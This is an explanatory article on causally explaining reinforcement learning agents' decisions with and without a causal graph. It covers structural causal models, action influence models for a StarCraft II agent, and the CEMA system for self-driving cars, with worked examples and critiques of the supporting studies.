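# Explaining reinforcement learning decisions causally without a causal graph

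## Causal explanation of a decision, with and without a graph

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

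In many current systems the policy is a large neural network, and people can't tell from its weights why it produced one action rather than another. A passenger whose self-driving car has just changed lanes may still want to know why. A causal explanation states what made the agent act as it did and what would have happened otherwise. The standard formal tool for this is the structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that gives each variable in terms of its direct causes and a noise term. Writing an SCM requires stating which variables influence which, usually as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and no loops. An expert can draw this graph for a game with a dozen quantities, but drawing one for a busy road is much harder. Graph-free methods are designed to explain decisions without a stated graph over the variables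 that their explanations mention, though they may still make causal assumptions.

### One lane change, three kinds of question

A self-driving car is following another car towards a junction. The car ahead brakes, and the self-driving car changes lanes. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scene to introduce CEMA, a system that answers passengers' questions by simulating alternatives. In the paper's version, the car ahead slows because it is about to turn off.

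A small SCM for the scene needs three variables, each 0 or 1: J for whether a junction is near, B for whether the car ahead brakes, and L for whether the self-driving car changes lanes. U1, U2 and U3 are independent noise terms, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The numbers are illustrative.

- J = 1 if U1 < 0.5, otherwise 0
- B = 1 if U2 < 0.2 + 0.6 × J, otherwise 0
- L = 1 if U3 < 0.1 + 0.3 × B + 0.2 × J, otherwise 0

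In these equations, half of all scenes are near a junction. The car ahead brakes in 80% of those scenes and in 20% of the rest. The self-driving car has a baseline 10% chance of changing lanes. This rises by 30 percentage points if the car ahead brakes and by 20 points if a junction is near, since the self-driving car may need a different lane for its route. The last equation is the agent's policy, where U3 represents everything other than J and B that affects the choice.

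The graph has three arrows: from J to B, from J to L, and from B to L. It has no arrow from L to B, so it assumes that the lane change does not cause the car ahead to brake. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the assumptions of a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out an influence that an arrow would only allow. J is a confounder because it influences both the supposed cause (the braking) and the outcome (the lane change).

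Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about such a system into seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is about association, such as what an observer finds by counting lane changes over many drives. The car changes lanes in 56% of the scenes in which the car ahead brakes and in 14% of the others. This 42-point gap overstates the effect of braking, because braking mostly happens near junctions, where the car changes lanes more often anyway.

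An interventional question (doing) is about what happens, on average, when a variable is set to a given value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. For example, a test driver in the front car could toss a coin to decide whether to brake or hold speed. To calculate the result, we replace the equation for B with B = 1 or B = 0 and leave the other two equations unchanged. The self-driving car then changes lanes in 50% of scenes with braking and 20% without, so the effect of braking is 30 percentage points, not 42.

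The passenger is asking about this particular drive, rather than about either average. A junction was near, the car ahead braked, and the passenger's car changed lanes. Whether it would have changed lanes had the car ahead not braked is a counterfactual question (imagining), which starts from the observed facts. Since the car did change lanes, U3 must have been below 0.6, and every value from 0 to 0.6 remains equally likely. If we set B to 0 and keep U3 the same, the car changes lanes only if U3 is below 0.3, which is half of the remaining range. So there is a 50% chance that the car would have changed lanes even without the braking. For an arbitrary drive near a junction with no braking, the chance is 30%. It is higher for this drive because the lane change is evidence that U3 was low, and a low U3 makes the car more likely to change lanes whether or not the car ahead brakes.

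Confusing seeing with doing can make the worse treatment look better, as well as inflate an effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else. Under A, the youngest 40% of the population would recover; under B, fewer would, say the youngest 20%. The records then show that nobody on A recovers and 25% of those on B do, so B looks better. But if everyone received the same treatment, 40% would recover with A and only 20% with B. An agent that learns from hospital logs that omit age has the same kind of hidden confounder in its data.

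The MDP cannot answer all these questions, even though it describes the whole task. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example of a shop in which the same human errors affect both the manager's orders and the contents of the stockroom. In the records, when the stockroom is empty and the manager orders nothing, the stockroom is full the next day 10% of the time. If an agent free of those errors decides to order nothing, it is full 82% of the time. An MDP's table of transition probabilities could contain either number and look equally valid. Such a table answers only one kind of question, and it omits the noise terms needed to answer the passenger's question.

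### What it takes to draw the whole graph

Three yes-or-no variables describe traffic only very roughly. Gyevnar and colleagues object to using SCMs for complex, changing systems because it is hard to include every causal factor while keeping the model readable for users, the model may grow to an intractable size, and it may need frequent recomputing as the system changes.

Part of the difficulty is that drivers react to each other. The self-driving car moves left because the car ahead is slow. A driver in the left lane sees it coming and brakes, and the self-driving car responds to that. With one node per car, the influences form a cycle, which a DAG cannot contain. Influences also appear and disappear over time. *SPARTAN* (2024), a paper on learned models of physical scenes, gives the example of two objects. When they are far apart, no arrow joins them because they cannot affect each other's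 next state, but an arrow does join them when they are about to collide.

A causal graph of a traffic scene can become very large. Gyevnar and colleagues extended one of their test scenes to 20 vehicles. If four variables describe each vehicle (two position coordinates, a heading and a speed), the scene has 80 variables at any instant. Five seconds at 20 steps a second make 100 steps, so the graph has 8,000 nodes. Each of the 80 variables at one step might influence each of the 80 at the next, which gives up to 6,400 possible arrows between consecutive steps and about 634,000 over the whole five seconds. Somebody has to decide whether each arrow belongs in the graph. Including actions, goals and rewards would make the graph larger still.

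That count makes graphs look worse than they are. If each car has a separate node for each moment, the cars' reactions to one another no longer form a loop, because every arrow points forward in time. One car's position influences another's speed a twentieth of a second later, which influences the first car's position after that. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, note that this approach often removes cycles that arise from relationships over time. Under the Markov assumption, the only direct links are those from the present state and action to the next state (*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, 2024), which rules out some 31 million conceivable arrows that would skip one or more steps.

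If the same influences hold at every step, a condition known as causal stationarity, the remaining arrows can be drawn once instead of a hundred times, which reduces the number of decisions from 634,000 to 6,400. If all vehicles also obey the same physics and rules, it is enough to specify how a vehicle's four variables depend on its own previous four and on the previous four of any one other vehicle, which takes 32 decisions.

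Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, take this line and cite the objections of Gyevnar and colleagues as obstacles to overcome. They define variables that refer back to the previous time step, so the graph stays the same size even when it is used to compute over a long period. They also prove that the set of vehicles can vary over time under a relaxed form of stationarity. They propose that engineers build the graph from existing knowledge of vehicle motion, control systems and planning. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) uses an SCM of roughly this type, rolled out over time with influences that reach back one step.

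So size alone does not rule the graph out. The drawback of the compression is that a set of arrows valid at every step must include every influence that ever occurs, and in traffic almost any vehicle can at some point affect almost any other. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the graph between time steps is fully connected for this reason, even though at most steps the things in the scene do not interact. If a graph's assumptions are encoded in its missing arrows, a graph with nearly all its arrows present explains almost nothing about why this car changed lanes at this moment.

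The usual remedy is a local graph, which keeps only the arrows that are active in the current state. *Causal Process Models* (2025) even constructs a new interaction graph for each time step. This describes each moment much more precisely, but a person or an algorithm has to find the right graph at every step, which is close to the complaint about recomputing that Gyevnar and colleagues began with.

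A causal graph built from known physics also describes driving in terms of positions, speeds and forces, while a passenger wants to hear that the car ahead was about to turn off. Howard and Kunze remark that even where an algorithm can recover a graph from data, the equations for such high-level relationships are much harder to obtain.

### Four degrees of commitment

Methods for explaining an agent's decisions differ in how much causal structure someone has to specify. They fall roughly into four groups, which sometimes overlap.

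The most demanding option is to have an expert draw the causal graph. Action influence models, which explain an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, take this approach, and *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) lists the need for a structure from domain experts among their limitations. Once the graph exists, equations can be fitted to data, and the resulting model can be used to answer all three kinds of question. The graph alone is not enough to answer them. In the clinic example, changing one sign in the equation for recovery makes treatment B the better one without changing the graph.

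The arrows can also come from sources other than experts. An MDP already supplies a coarse template, the steps of a planning algorithm can supply a finer one, and a learning procedure can propose arrows from data. Zhang and colleagues use a learning procedure that estimates the effect of each recorded feature on each of the others and draws an arrow where the estimate is clearly different from zero. In their main test, another strategy game, experts still nominated the features (the number of enemy barracks, for example). The estimates also rest on the assumption that the recorded features include every relevant confounder.

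A forward model is a simulator or learned model that produces possible futures, called rollouts, from a given state. It doesn't require anyone to draw a causal graph, since its causal structure is implicit in the code or weights. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) shows how to treat any such program as a causal model. To intervene, one fixes a variable at the chosen value, runs the program while ignoring every instruction that would overwrite that variable, and reads off the result. This works even for a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) extends the treatment to programs with random steps, which produce most rollouts.

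For the lane change, one would start the simulator just before the braking, keep the front car at a steady speed, and count lane changes over many rollouts. With a junction near, the share of rollouts with a lane change would settle at 30%. The answer to the passenger's question is 50%, and the rollouts would not reproduce it because each one draws new noise and nobody recorded the noise of the actual drive. Gyevnar and colleagues, like many others in this area, call such alternative rollouts "counterfactual". In the stricter sense used here, they are interventional, because they show what would happen in situations like this one rather than what would have happened on this drive.

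Intervening on a running program can also change other variables when it forces a variable to the value it would have taken anyway, which cannot happen in an SCM. In Ibeling and Icard's example, Alf is in trouble, and his neighbours Bea and Cam each check whether the other is already helping. Each sees nobody and sets out, so both end up helping. If an intervention fixes from the start that Bea is helping, Cam sees her and stays at home. Ibeling and Icard accept that a time stamp on each variable removes the puzzle, but think it excessive always to demand one. When someone asks a driving simulator "what if the car ahead had braked?", they therefore need to specify when the braking begins.

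The potential outcomes approach relies least on a graph. A potential outcome is the result that a case would have under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. In a driving scene, one potential outcome is whether the self-driving car changes lanes if the car ahead brakes, and the other is whether it changes lanes if the car ahead does not brake. The causal effect is the difference between the two. Nobody ever observes both for the same scene, so analysts mostly estimate average effects over many scenes. In an SCM, potential outcomes are derived from the equations, whereas this approach starts with potential outcomes and may have no equations.

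In place of a graph the analyst takes on four assumptions, which Gorbach and colleagues set out:

- Consistency: the observed result is the potential outcome for the action that in fact occurred.
- Positivity: every case had some chance of each action.
- Stable unit treatment value: the result in one case does not depend on the actions in other cases.
- Unconfoundedness: among cases that agree on the recorded background variables, the action is unrelated to the potential outcomes.

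The method works even if the background variables influence each other in cycles or in no particular direction, as long as the four assumptions hold. It therefore requires less than a DAG does. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) discusses why much empirical work in economics is closer in spirit to this approach than to DAGs. The third assumption is hard to satisfy in traffic, because one driver's braking affects the next driver. An analyst can address this by treating a whole scene, rather than a single car, as one case.

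### Assumptions without arrows

An explanation can still make causal assumptions without an explicit graph. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) proves that a potential-outcome model matches some SCM if and only if it can be extended to cover every possible intervention without breaking two rules. The first, which Bea and Cam broke, is that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. The second is a companion rule for variables that influence each other. The paper also proves that any potential-outcome model, even one that breaks the rules, is a coarser description of a model that does match an SCM. A set of structural equations is therefore always available, even if nobody writes it down.

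Unconfoundedness is effectively an assumption about the arrows in a causal graph, even if no one draws the graph. In the lane-change example, it holds if the analyst has recorded J. If not, the estimated effect of braking is 42 points instead of 30, and the analyst can't detect the error from the data on B and L.

Recording more variables and adjusting for them all is not safe either. Gorbach and colleagues construct a case in which two unobserved factors both influence a recorded variable C. One also influences the treatment and the other the outcome, while C itself influences neither. Without adjustment, the estimated effect is correct, with a magnitude of 0.16. Adjusting for C shrinks it to 0.06, because comparing only cases with the same C creates an association between the two hidden factors. This problem is easy to see on a DAG, but in a list of background variables C looks like any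 other. They add that simulation studies find this bias mild in practice unless the dependencies are strong, so the example shows that the bias can occur but not how often it does.

A forward model's assumptions are less visible. Its rollouts explain a decision on the road only if an intervention has the same effect in the simulator as it would on the road. There is some reason to expect this of hand-written physics, but for a model learned from recordings, it depends largely on what the recordings contain. If they leave out J, the model would learn that the car changes lanes 56% of the time after braking and 14% of the time otherwise. Anyone who fixed B in its rollouts would get the same figures, now labelled as the effect of an intervention.

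## A hand-drawn causal graph for a StarCraft II agent

A causal graph at least makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can dispute them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) used one to explain an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, put up buildings, train an army and try to destroy the opponent. They call their tool an action influence model. Several later papers start from its weaknesses, mainly that somebody has to draw the graph by hand.

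### Arrows that carry actions

The agent plays a simplified version of the game with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit, and attack. Nine variables describe the state: the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and allied units; the health and location of the allied units; the location of the enemy; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

In an ordinary SCM, an action would be one more variable with its own node. In an action influence model it is a label on an arrow, and the arrow applies only when the agent takes that action. The graph that Madumal and colleagues drew has twelve arrows:

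- Build a supply depot: from workers to supply depots.
- Build barracks: from workers to barracks.
- Train a unit: from supply depots to allied units, and from barracks to allied units.
- Attack: from the number, health and location of allied units and from the enemy's location, each to destroyed units and to destroyed buildings.

The graph's nine variables form 36 pairs, 24 of which are unconnected. Each missing arrow is an assumption that neither variable directly affects the other. The method treats every variable with no outgoing arrows as a reward, including destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

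The program learns the equations while the agent trains, so the expert doesn't have to supply them. It stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches of these records and uses regression to update the equations for the action in each record. For a record in which the agent built a supply depot, for example, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of supply depots from the number of workers. The arrows determine which inputs each equation may use. Madumal and colleagues accept that the equations will be approximate, but argue that stating the direction of the arrows is much easier than learning a full model of the game, and that the arrows can be tested against data afterwards.

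### From an action to its reward

When a user asks why the agent built a supply depot, the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. The chain runs from supply depots to allied units, and then to destroyed units and destroyed buildings. Supply depots affect allied units because they raise the limit on the size of an army. A full chain from a larger graph could overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the variable that the action changes, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards.

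The program uses two chains to answer a "why not" question. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 allied units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program finds the chain for the depot and the chain for the barracks, which runs from barracks through allied units to the same two rewards. It then sets up an alternative state in which building barracks would have been the better choice, identical to the real one except that it has 3 supply depots instead of 1. The program keeps only this difference and adds the rewards. A template turns the result into a sentence that leaves out both numbers, saying that the depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

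The source of the 3 is unclear. Under the formal definition, variables upstream of the rejected action keep their current values, and the program recomputes those downstream. Supply depots are not downstream of barracks in the graph, so nothing in the definition changes their number from 1 to 3. Madumal and colleagues say only that the explanation needs the optimal or maximum value of the variable at that moment.

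The method fills in every state variable from the observed state and then predicts forward with the regressions. It never recovers the noise of this particular game, so its answer is also not strictly counterfactual.

These chains also leave out how the agent decides, because the equations describe how the game responds to actions and do not include the policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, acknowledges that the equations explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. Such an explanation is teleological, meaning that it gives the goal the action served, whereas a mechanistic explanation would give what caused the action.

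### Six computational tests and 120 people

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the fitted equations could predict the agent's next action in StarCraft II and five standard benchmark tasks. The program feeds the current state into every equation and finds the one whose prediction differs most from the variable's actual value. It predicts that the agent will take the action attached to that equation, on the reasoning that a good agent will take the action with the biggest impact.

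With the best of three regression methods in each task, accuracy ranged from 57% for BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot, to 95% for StarCraft II. BipedalWalker has continuous actions, which the model can't handle well. The paper gives no simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most common action, so the middling scores of around 70% are hard to judge. The test also assumes the agent acts sensibly, so it would work worst on the agent's blunders, which are often the decisions people most want explained.

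Fitting the equations by linear regression took less than 0.15 seconds in every task, and neural networks rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra time. Answering a question then takes a short search through nine nodes and no simulated games.

For the human study, the team recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them into four groups of 30. One group watched the agent play and received no explanations. Another received explanations based on an older template, in which the reason given for an action is that it is likely to increase some relevant variable. The third group received causal explanations from the graph described above, and the fourth received them from a more detailed version that included the game's low-level actions.

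Participants watched five 15-second clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask "why" or "why not" about any action. Each answer was a sentence and a picture of the relevant part of the graph. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four of these clips could be explained by a chain they had already seen, with different values, and the other four required them to combine chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

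The group with the simpler causal graph averaged 10.90 points out of 16, compared with 10.20 for the detailed graph, 8.97 for the older template and 8.53 for no explanation. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little about the agent. The simpler graph's lead was statistically significant over no explanation (p = 0.006) and over the template (p = 0.034), but the detailed graph's lead was not significant over either.

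This is reasonable evidence that short causal chains help people predict what an agent will do, though the effect is only about two points, or one extra correct prediction in eight. Participants who asked more questions did no better than those who asked fewer, which is a little surprising if the explanations caused the improvement.

Participants rated the simpler causal explanations as more complete, more sufficiently detailed and more satisfying than the template explanations, but did not report understanding significantly more. They also rated their trust in the agent, including their confidence in it and whether they found it predictable, reliable and safe. Average trust was higher with causal explanations, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer interaction to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy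 player.

### Actions that make later actions possible

In the follow-up, thirty participants first wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour, and many of these referred to something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers to attack. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, storm water that freezes overnight makes it possible for someone to slip, and the slip causes an accident.

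The new method adds two learned parts to the hand-drawn graph. A small recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts what the paper calls the distal action, the later action that depends most on the current one. A decision tree learns to imitate the agent's policy, so explanations can refer to the conditions under which the agent picks an action. When a user asks why the agent is training a marine instead of building barracks, the answer can now be that the army is below its optimal size and that training the marine makes an attack possible.

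The tree also produces contrasts more transparently than the original equations did. In one example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a supply depot, a choice for which the tree requires more than 2 barracks. When the program lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just past the threshold, the tree switches to building barracks. A real game can't have 1.99 barracks, but a reader can at least see which condition would have changed the choice.

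In all six tasks, the tree predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the structural equations did, although the gain was tiny in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

| Task | State variables / actions | Structural equations (best of three regressions) | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 / 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
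| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

Ninety new participants then each tried three scenarios built with StarCraft II: a battle, a rescue mission, and a building task in which the participant worked alongside the agent. Each person got no explanations in one scenario, the original causal explanations in another, and distal explanations in the third. In the building task, participants were asked what they should do next. They answered correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations, 50% with the original ones, and 46% with none. In the battle and the rescue, participants did better with distal explanations than with none, but the improvement over the original causal explanations was not statistically significant.

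These results also cast some doubt on the earlier study. The original causal explanations clearly failed to beat no explanation in the rescue and building tasks. In the battle, which is closest to the game in the 120-person study, their advantage was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.019) but narrowly missed significance in another (p = 0.056).

The follow-up still needs a graph that is faithful to the task. The team drew one by hand for each StarCraft II scenario and each benchmark, and acknowledges that this "may become infeasible in larger domains". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies the hand-crafted causal model as the shortcoming of the approach.

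### Scoring the causes of an action

Unlike action influence models, which trace an action's effects, *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) traces its causes. It makes the action a node, with arrows running into it from every feature of the state, and scores each feature's influence on the choice.

Their method needs the arrows among the state features and between time steps in advance, either from background knowledge or from an algorithm that infers them from data. In their experiments they supply a graph for each problem and learn only the equations. Each equation is a function of the direct causes plus noise, so the program can recover the noise exactly by subtracting the function's value from the observed value. It then raises one feature by a small amount δ, lets the change spread through the graph with the noise held fixed, and computes the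 new action. If a is the original action and a′ the new one, the feature's importance is |a′ − a| / δ. This score is counterfactual in the strict sense, provided the equations are right.

A small example, simplified from theirs, shows how the arrows between features affect importance scores. Suppose feature X influences feature Y through Y = X + U, where U is noise, and the action is A = X + Y². If X = 1 and Y = 3, then U = 2 and A = 10. Raising X by 0.1 also raises Y to 3.1, so A becomes 10.71 and the importance of X is 7.1. A saliency method, which changes one input at a time, would hold Y at 3 and give X an importance of 1.

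Wang and colleagues compare their scores with an action influence model on a crop-irrigation problem. The action influence model can explain that the agent waters the crop to increase its weight and so the final yield. The scores also cover humidity, solar radiation and rainfall, though the policy never observes rainfall directly. The method can also measure how much an earlier state or action affected the current choice, by joining copies of the graph across time steps. In a simplified game of blackjack, the player's earlier actions mattered more the closer they were to the current one.

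When actions are discrete, a small change to a feature often doesn't change the action, so even features that matter can score zero. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second score based on the change in expected future reward. They warn that it can highlight features that affect the reward but not the choice, such as crop pests in the irrigation problem. They tested both scores in simulations of small problems and did not run a human study.

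### When an arrow is missing or reversed

A graph gives the user a chain of named steps, so a player who disagrees can point to the step that looks wrong. In the standard game, a player needs a supply depot before building barracks, and ITNEXT's *Refine Your Sparse PySC2 Agent*, a programming tutorial for the game, builds this rule into its agent. But the StarCraft II graph has no arrow from supply depots to barracks. If an agent builds its first depot so that it can build barracks, the chain of reasons will skip the barracks and go straight to allied units.

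The gap also affects distal explanations, which can include a predicted later action only if it appears in the current action's causal chain. "Build barracks" is not in the chain for supply depots, so the program would discard it even if the neural network predicted it correctly. One of the thirty participants in the preliminary study wrote that the agent should build supply depots before barracks, which is the kind of link the method was meant to capture.

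A worked example in the follow-up shows the same loss. In the decision tree, the agent builds a supply depot when it has 4 allied units and 1 barracks. The program then removes variables that are not on the action's causal chain, which leaves only the allied units. (The paper's running text gives barracks as the remaining variable, but the worked example and the graph agree on allied units.) According to the tree, the number of barracks helped determine the choice, but the explanation omits it because the hand-drawn graph has no arrow placing it on that chain.

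Other errors would change the agent's apparent goals. If the expert had forgotten the arrow from supply depots to allied units, supply depots would have no outgoing arrow, and the method would treat them as a reward. The explanation for building a depot would then be that the agent wanted more supply depots because its goal was to have more supply depots.

If the expert instead reversed the arrow between barracks and allied units, barracks would become a reward. Every chain through allied units would end at barracks as well as at destroyed units and buildings. The program would explain a new supply depot partly as a way to get more barracks, with allied units as the intermediate step. A user who doesn't know the game would have no reason to doubt this explanation.

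Data can reveal some of these mistakes. For example, the records would show that training a unit does not add any barracks. But someone has to check, because the regression step fits equations for whatever arrows are drawn, even wrong ones. The numbers of barracks and units both tend to grow during a game, so an equation that predicts barracks from units might fit fairly well. Including every possible arrow doesn't solve the problem either. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) tested a full graph that used learned attention weights to identify the important influences, and found that it did not identify them accurately.

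The human studies would not have revealed a wrong arrow in the graph. The higher scores could come from the explanations' correct causal content or from their format, a short chain ending in a goal. Giving another group explanations from a graph with a few arrows deliberately reversed would have helped to separate the two, but no group received such explanations.

The importance scores of Wang and colleagues depend just as heavily on the arrows, and *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that an imperfect SCM biases them. In one test, a car must stop at the end of a route, and the policy depends only on the remaining distance. The graph has an arrow from distance travelled to distance remaining, so both receive the same peak importance, 0.502. If the arrow were reversed, changing the distance travelled would not affect the distance remaining, and the importance of distance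 travelled would fall to zero. The two distances always add up to the length of the route, so records of the drive fit either direction equally well.

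## CEMA: explaining a self-driving car by simulating alternatives

CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) explains a driving decision without requiring anyone to specify a causal graph. Gyevnar and colleagues built it for traffic, where they considered SCMs impractical. CEMA instead uses a forward model of the road to rerun the last few seconds of a drive many times, with the other drivers behaving differently in each run, and looks for what tends to accompany the car's decision.

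An expert still has to choose features that a passenger would recognise, such as "decelerating" or "slower than us", and write a function that computes them from raw positions and speeds.

### The planner behind the wheel

The car in the experiments runs IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning), a tree-search planner and not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For each nearby vehicle, IGP2 estimates where it may be heading and predicts up to three distinct trajectories. It then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in simulation and keeps a running estimate of each action's value (its Q-value) based on the rewards that followed. At the start of each simulation, the planner draws one goal and one trajectory for every other vehicle, then uses the Q-values to pick actions for the car, such as "continue", "change left" or "exit", until the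 car reaches its destination. By default, IGP2 runs 30 simulations per search, according to its software documentation.

IGP2 replans every two seconds, and its goals, actions and rewards already have names that a passenger could understand. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that CEMA would work with any system that has a suitable forward model, including one made from trained policies. That is plausible, but all their evidence comes from IGP2. If an agent had learned from a single total reward, CEMA would have only that one number to explain the agent's goals.

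CEMA also gets its predictions of other vehicles from IGP2. If IGP2 wrongly predicts that the car ahead will turn off, CEMA's explanation will contain the same mistake. A passenger needs the explanation to include that prediction to understand the decision, but relying on the same predictions makes CEMA a poor check on whether the decision was right.

### From a question to two rankings

Suppose the passenger asks why the car changed lanes. The researchers coded each question by hand as a structured query, which gives the type of question, the vehicle, the tense and the action. CEMA uses the query to find the time step u at which the lane change began, and then takes four steps:

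1. It goes back to a time τ, early enough that the lane change has not yet happened.
2. It simulates K possible futures from τ.
3. For each future, it records the motion of every vehicle, the car's rewards, and a label y, which is 1 if the lane change appears anywhere in that future and 0 if it does not.
4. It uses the K records to rank possible reasons for the lane change.

CEMA produces one ranking for teleological explanations and another for mechanistic ones. The teleological ranking uses the five components of the car's reward: time to the destination, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, collisions, and whether the car reaches its goal. For each component, CEMA computes

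w = (mean reward when y = 1) − (mean reward when y = 0)

and sorts the components by the absolute size of w. If time to the destination comes first and is shorter with the lane change, the passenger hears that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal.

The mechanistic ranking concerns the other vehicles. CEMA splits each rollout at u into an earlier and a later part. In each part, it describes every vehicle by yes-or-no features: whether it speeds up, slows down or holds its speed on average, whether it is faster or slower than the car, whether it stops, and which manoeuvre takes up most of the time. CEMA then fits a logistic regression, which predicts the yes-or-no outcome y from a weighted sum of these features, and uses the weights to rank them.

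The cut at u matters because one vehicle can influence the car in different ways at different times. For example, a vehicle may overtake the car, pull in front of it and then slow down. If its speed were averaged over the whole rollout, it would appear neither faster nor slower than the car, and its influence could be missing from the ranking.

The two rankings also use different values of τ. For the teleological ranking, CEMA goes back to just before the lane change, because the rewards depend only on what the car does from then on. For the mechanistic ranking, it goes back to the start of the car's previous action, but at least two seconds and at most five, so that the behaviour that led to the lane change can vary too.

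IGP2 considers some trajectories so unlikely that they would almost never appear in 100 rollouts. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore smooth its predictions. If a vehicle has d options and IGP2 gives one of them probability θ, the smoothed probability is

φ = (θ + α) / (1 + dα)

With α = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, predictions of 98%, 1% and 1% become about 83%, 8.5% and 8.5%. A rule-based text generator then turns the top-ranked reasons into an English sentence.

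### Why lightning gets the blame and oxygen doesn't

A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but people usually say the lightning caused it. CEMA's ranking comes from a theory of how people make such choices, called the counterfactual effect size model. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) tested the model in a series of experiments. According to the theory, people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and pick the factor with the largest effect on the outcome across those alternatives. In simple cases, the effect size is the correlation between the factor and the outcome.

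The imagined alternatives stay fairly close to what happened. For each basic variable, a person keeps the actual value with probability s and otherwise draws a new value according to how likely it was in the first place. The probability of imagining the value x is therefore

SP(x) = s·δ(x) + (1 − s)·Pr(x)

where δ(x) is 1 if x is what actually happened and 0 otherwise.

Quillien and Lucas illustrate this with a game in which Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes. One of the ten balls in the first box is green, and four of the ten in the second are blue. She wins only if she draws a green ball and a blue ball, and she draws both. If s = 0.5, people imagine a green ball in 55% of the alternatives and a blue ball in 70%. Across these alternatives, winning has a correlation of 0.72 with drawing green and 0.52 with drawing blue. The theory therefore predicts that people will give the green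 ball more credit.

The model fitted data from nine earlier studies well, but so did a version with s = 0 and a rival model based on whether a cause was necessary and sufficient. New experiments distinguished better between the three. In one pair of experiments, a player drew from three urns in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls were coloured, and needed two coloured balls to win. When all three balls were coloured, participants gave the most credit to the 50% urn (an average rating of 6.52 on a nine-point scale, against 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn). When only the balls from the 5% and 50% urns were coloured, participants rated the 5% urn higher than the 50% urn (7.65 against 6.36). The model predicted both patterns.

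| Experiment | Effect size model | Same model with s = 0 | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns, two coloured balls needed | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Three urns, one ball of each colour needed | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| A pinball-like game | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

The figures are correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. Each is calculated from only five to eight averages, and Quillien and Lucas fitted the value of s (0.73 for their own model) to the same experiments. The necessity-and-sufficiency model also did best in the second comparison. There is good evidence that people imagine alternatives close to what happened, but weaker evidence about what they compute from those alternatives. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested models in a more realistic situation with direct and indirect causes, and found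 that a new one, the Exogenous Sampler, performed as well as the leading models.

CEMA departs from the theory in ways that weaken this support. Its rollouts match the actual drive up to τ, but after that they sample the other vehicles' behaviour from IGP2's smoothed predictions, regardless of what those vehicles actually did. This is close to setting s = 0, the version that matched people's judgements worst.

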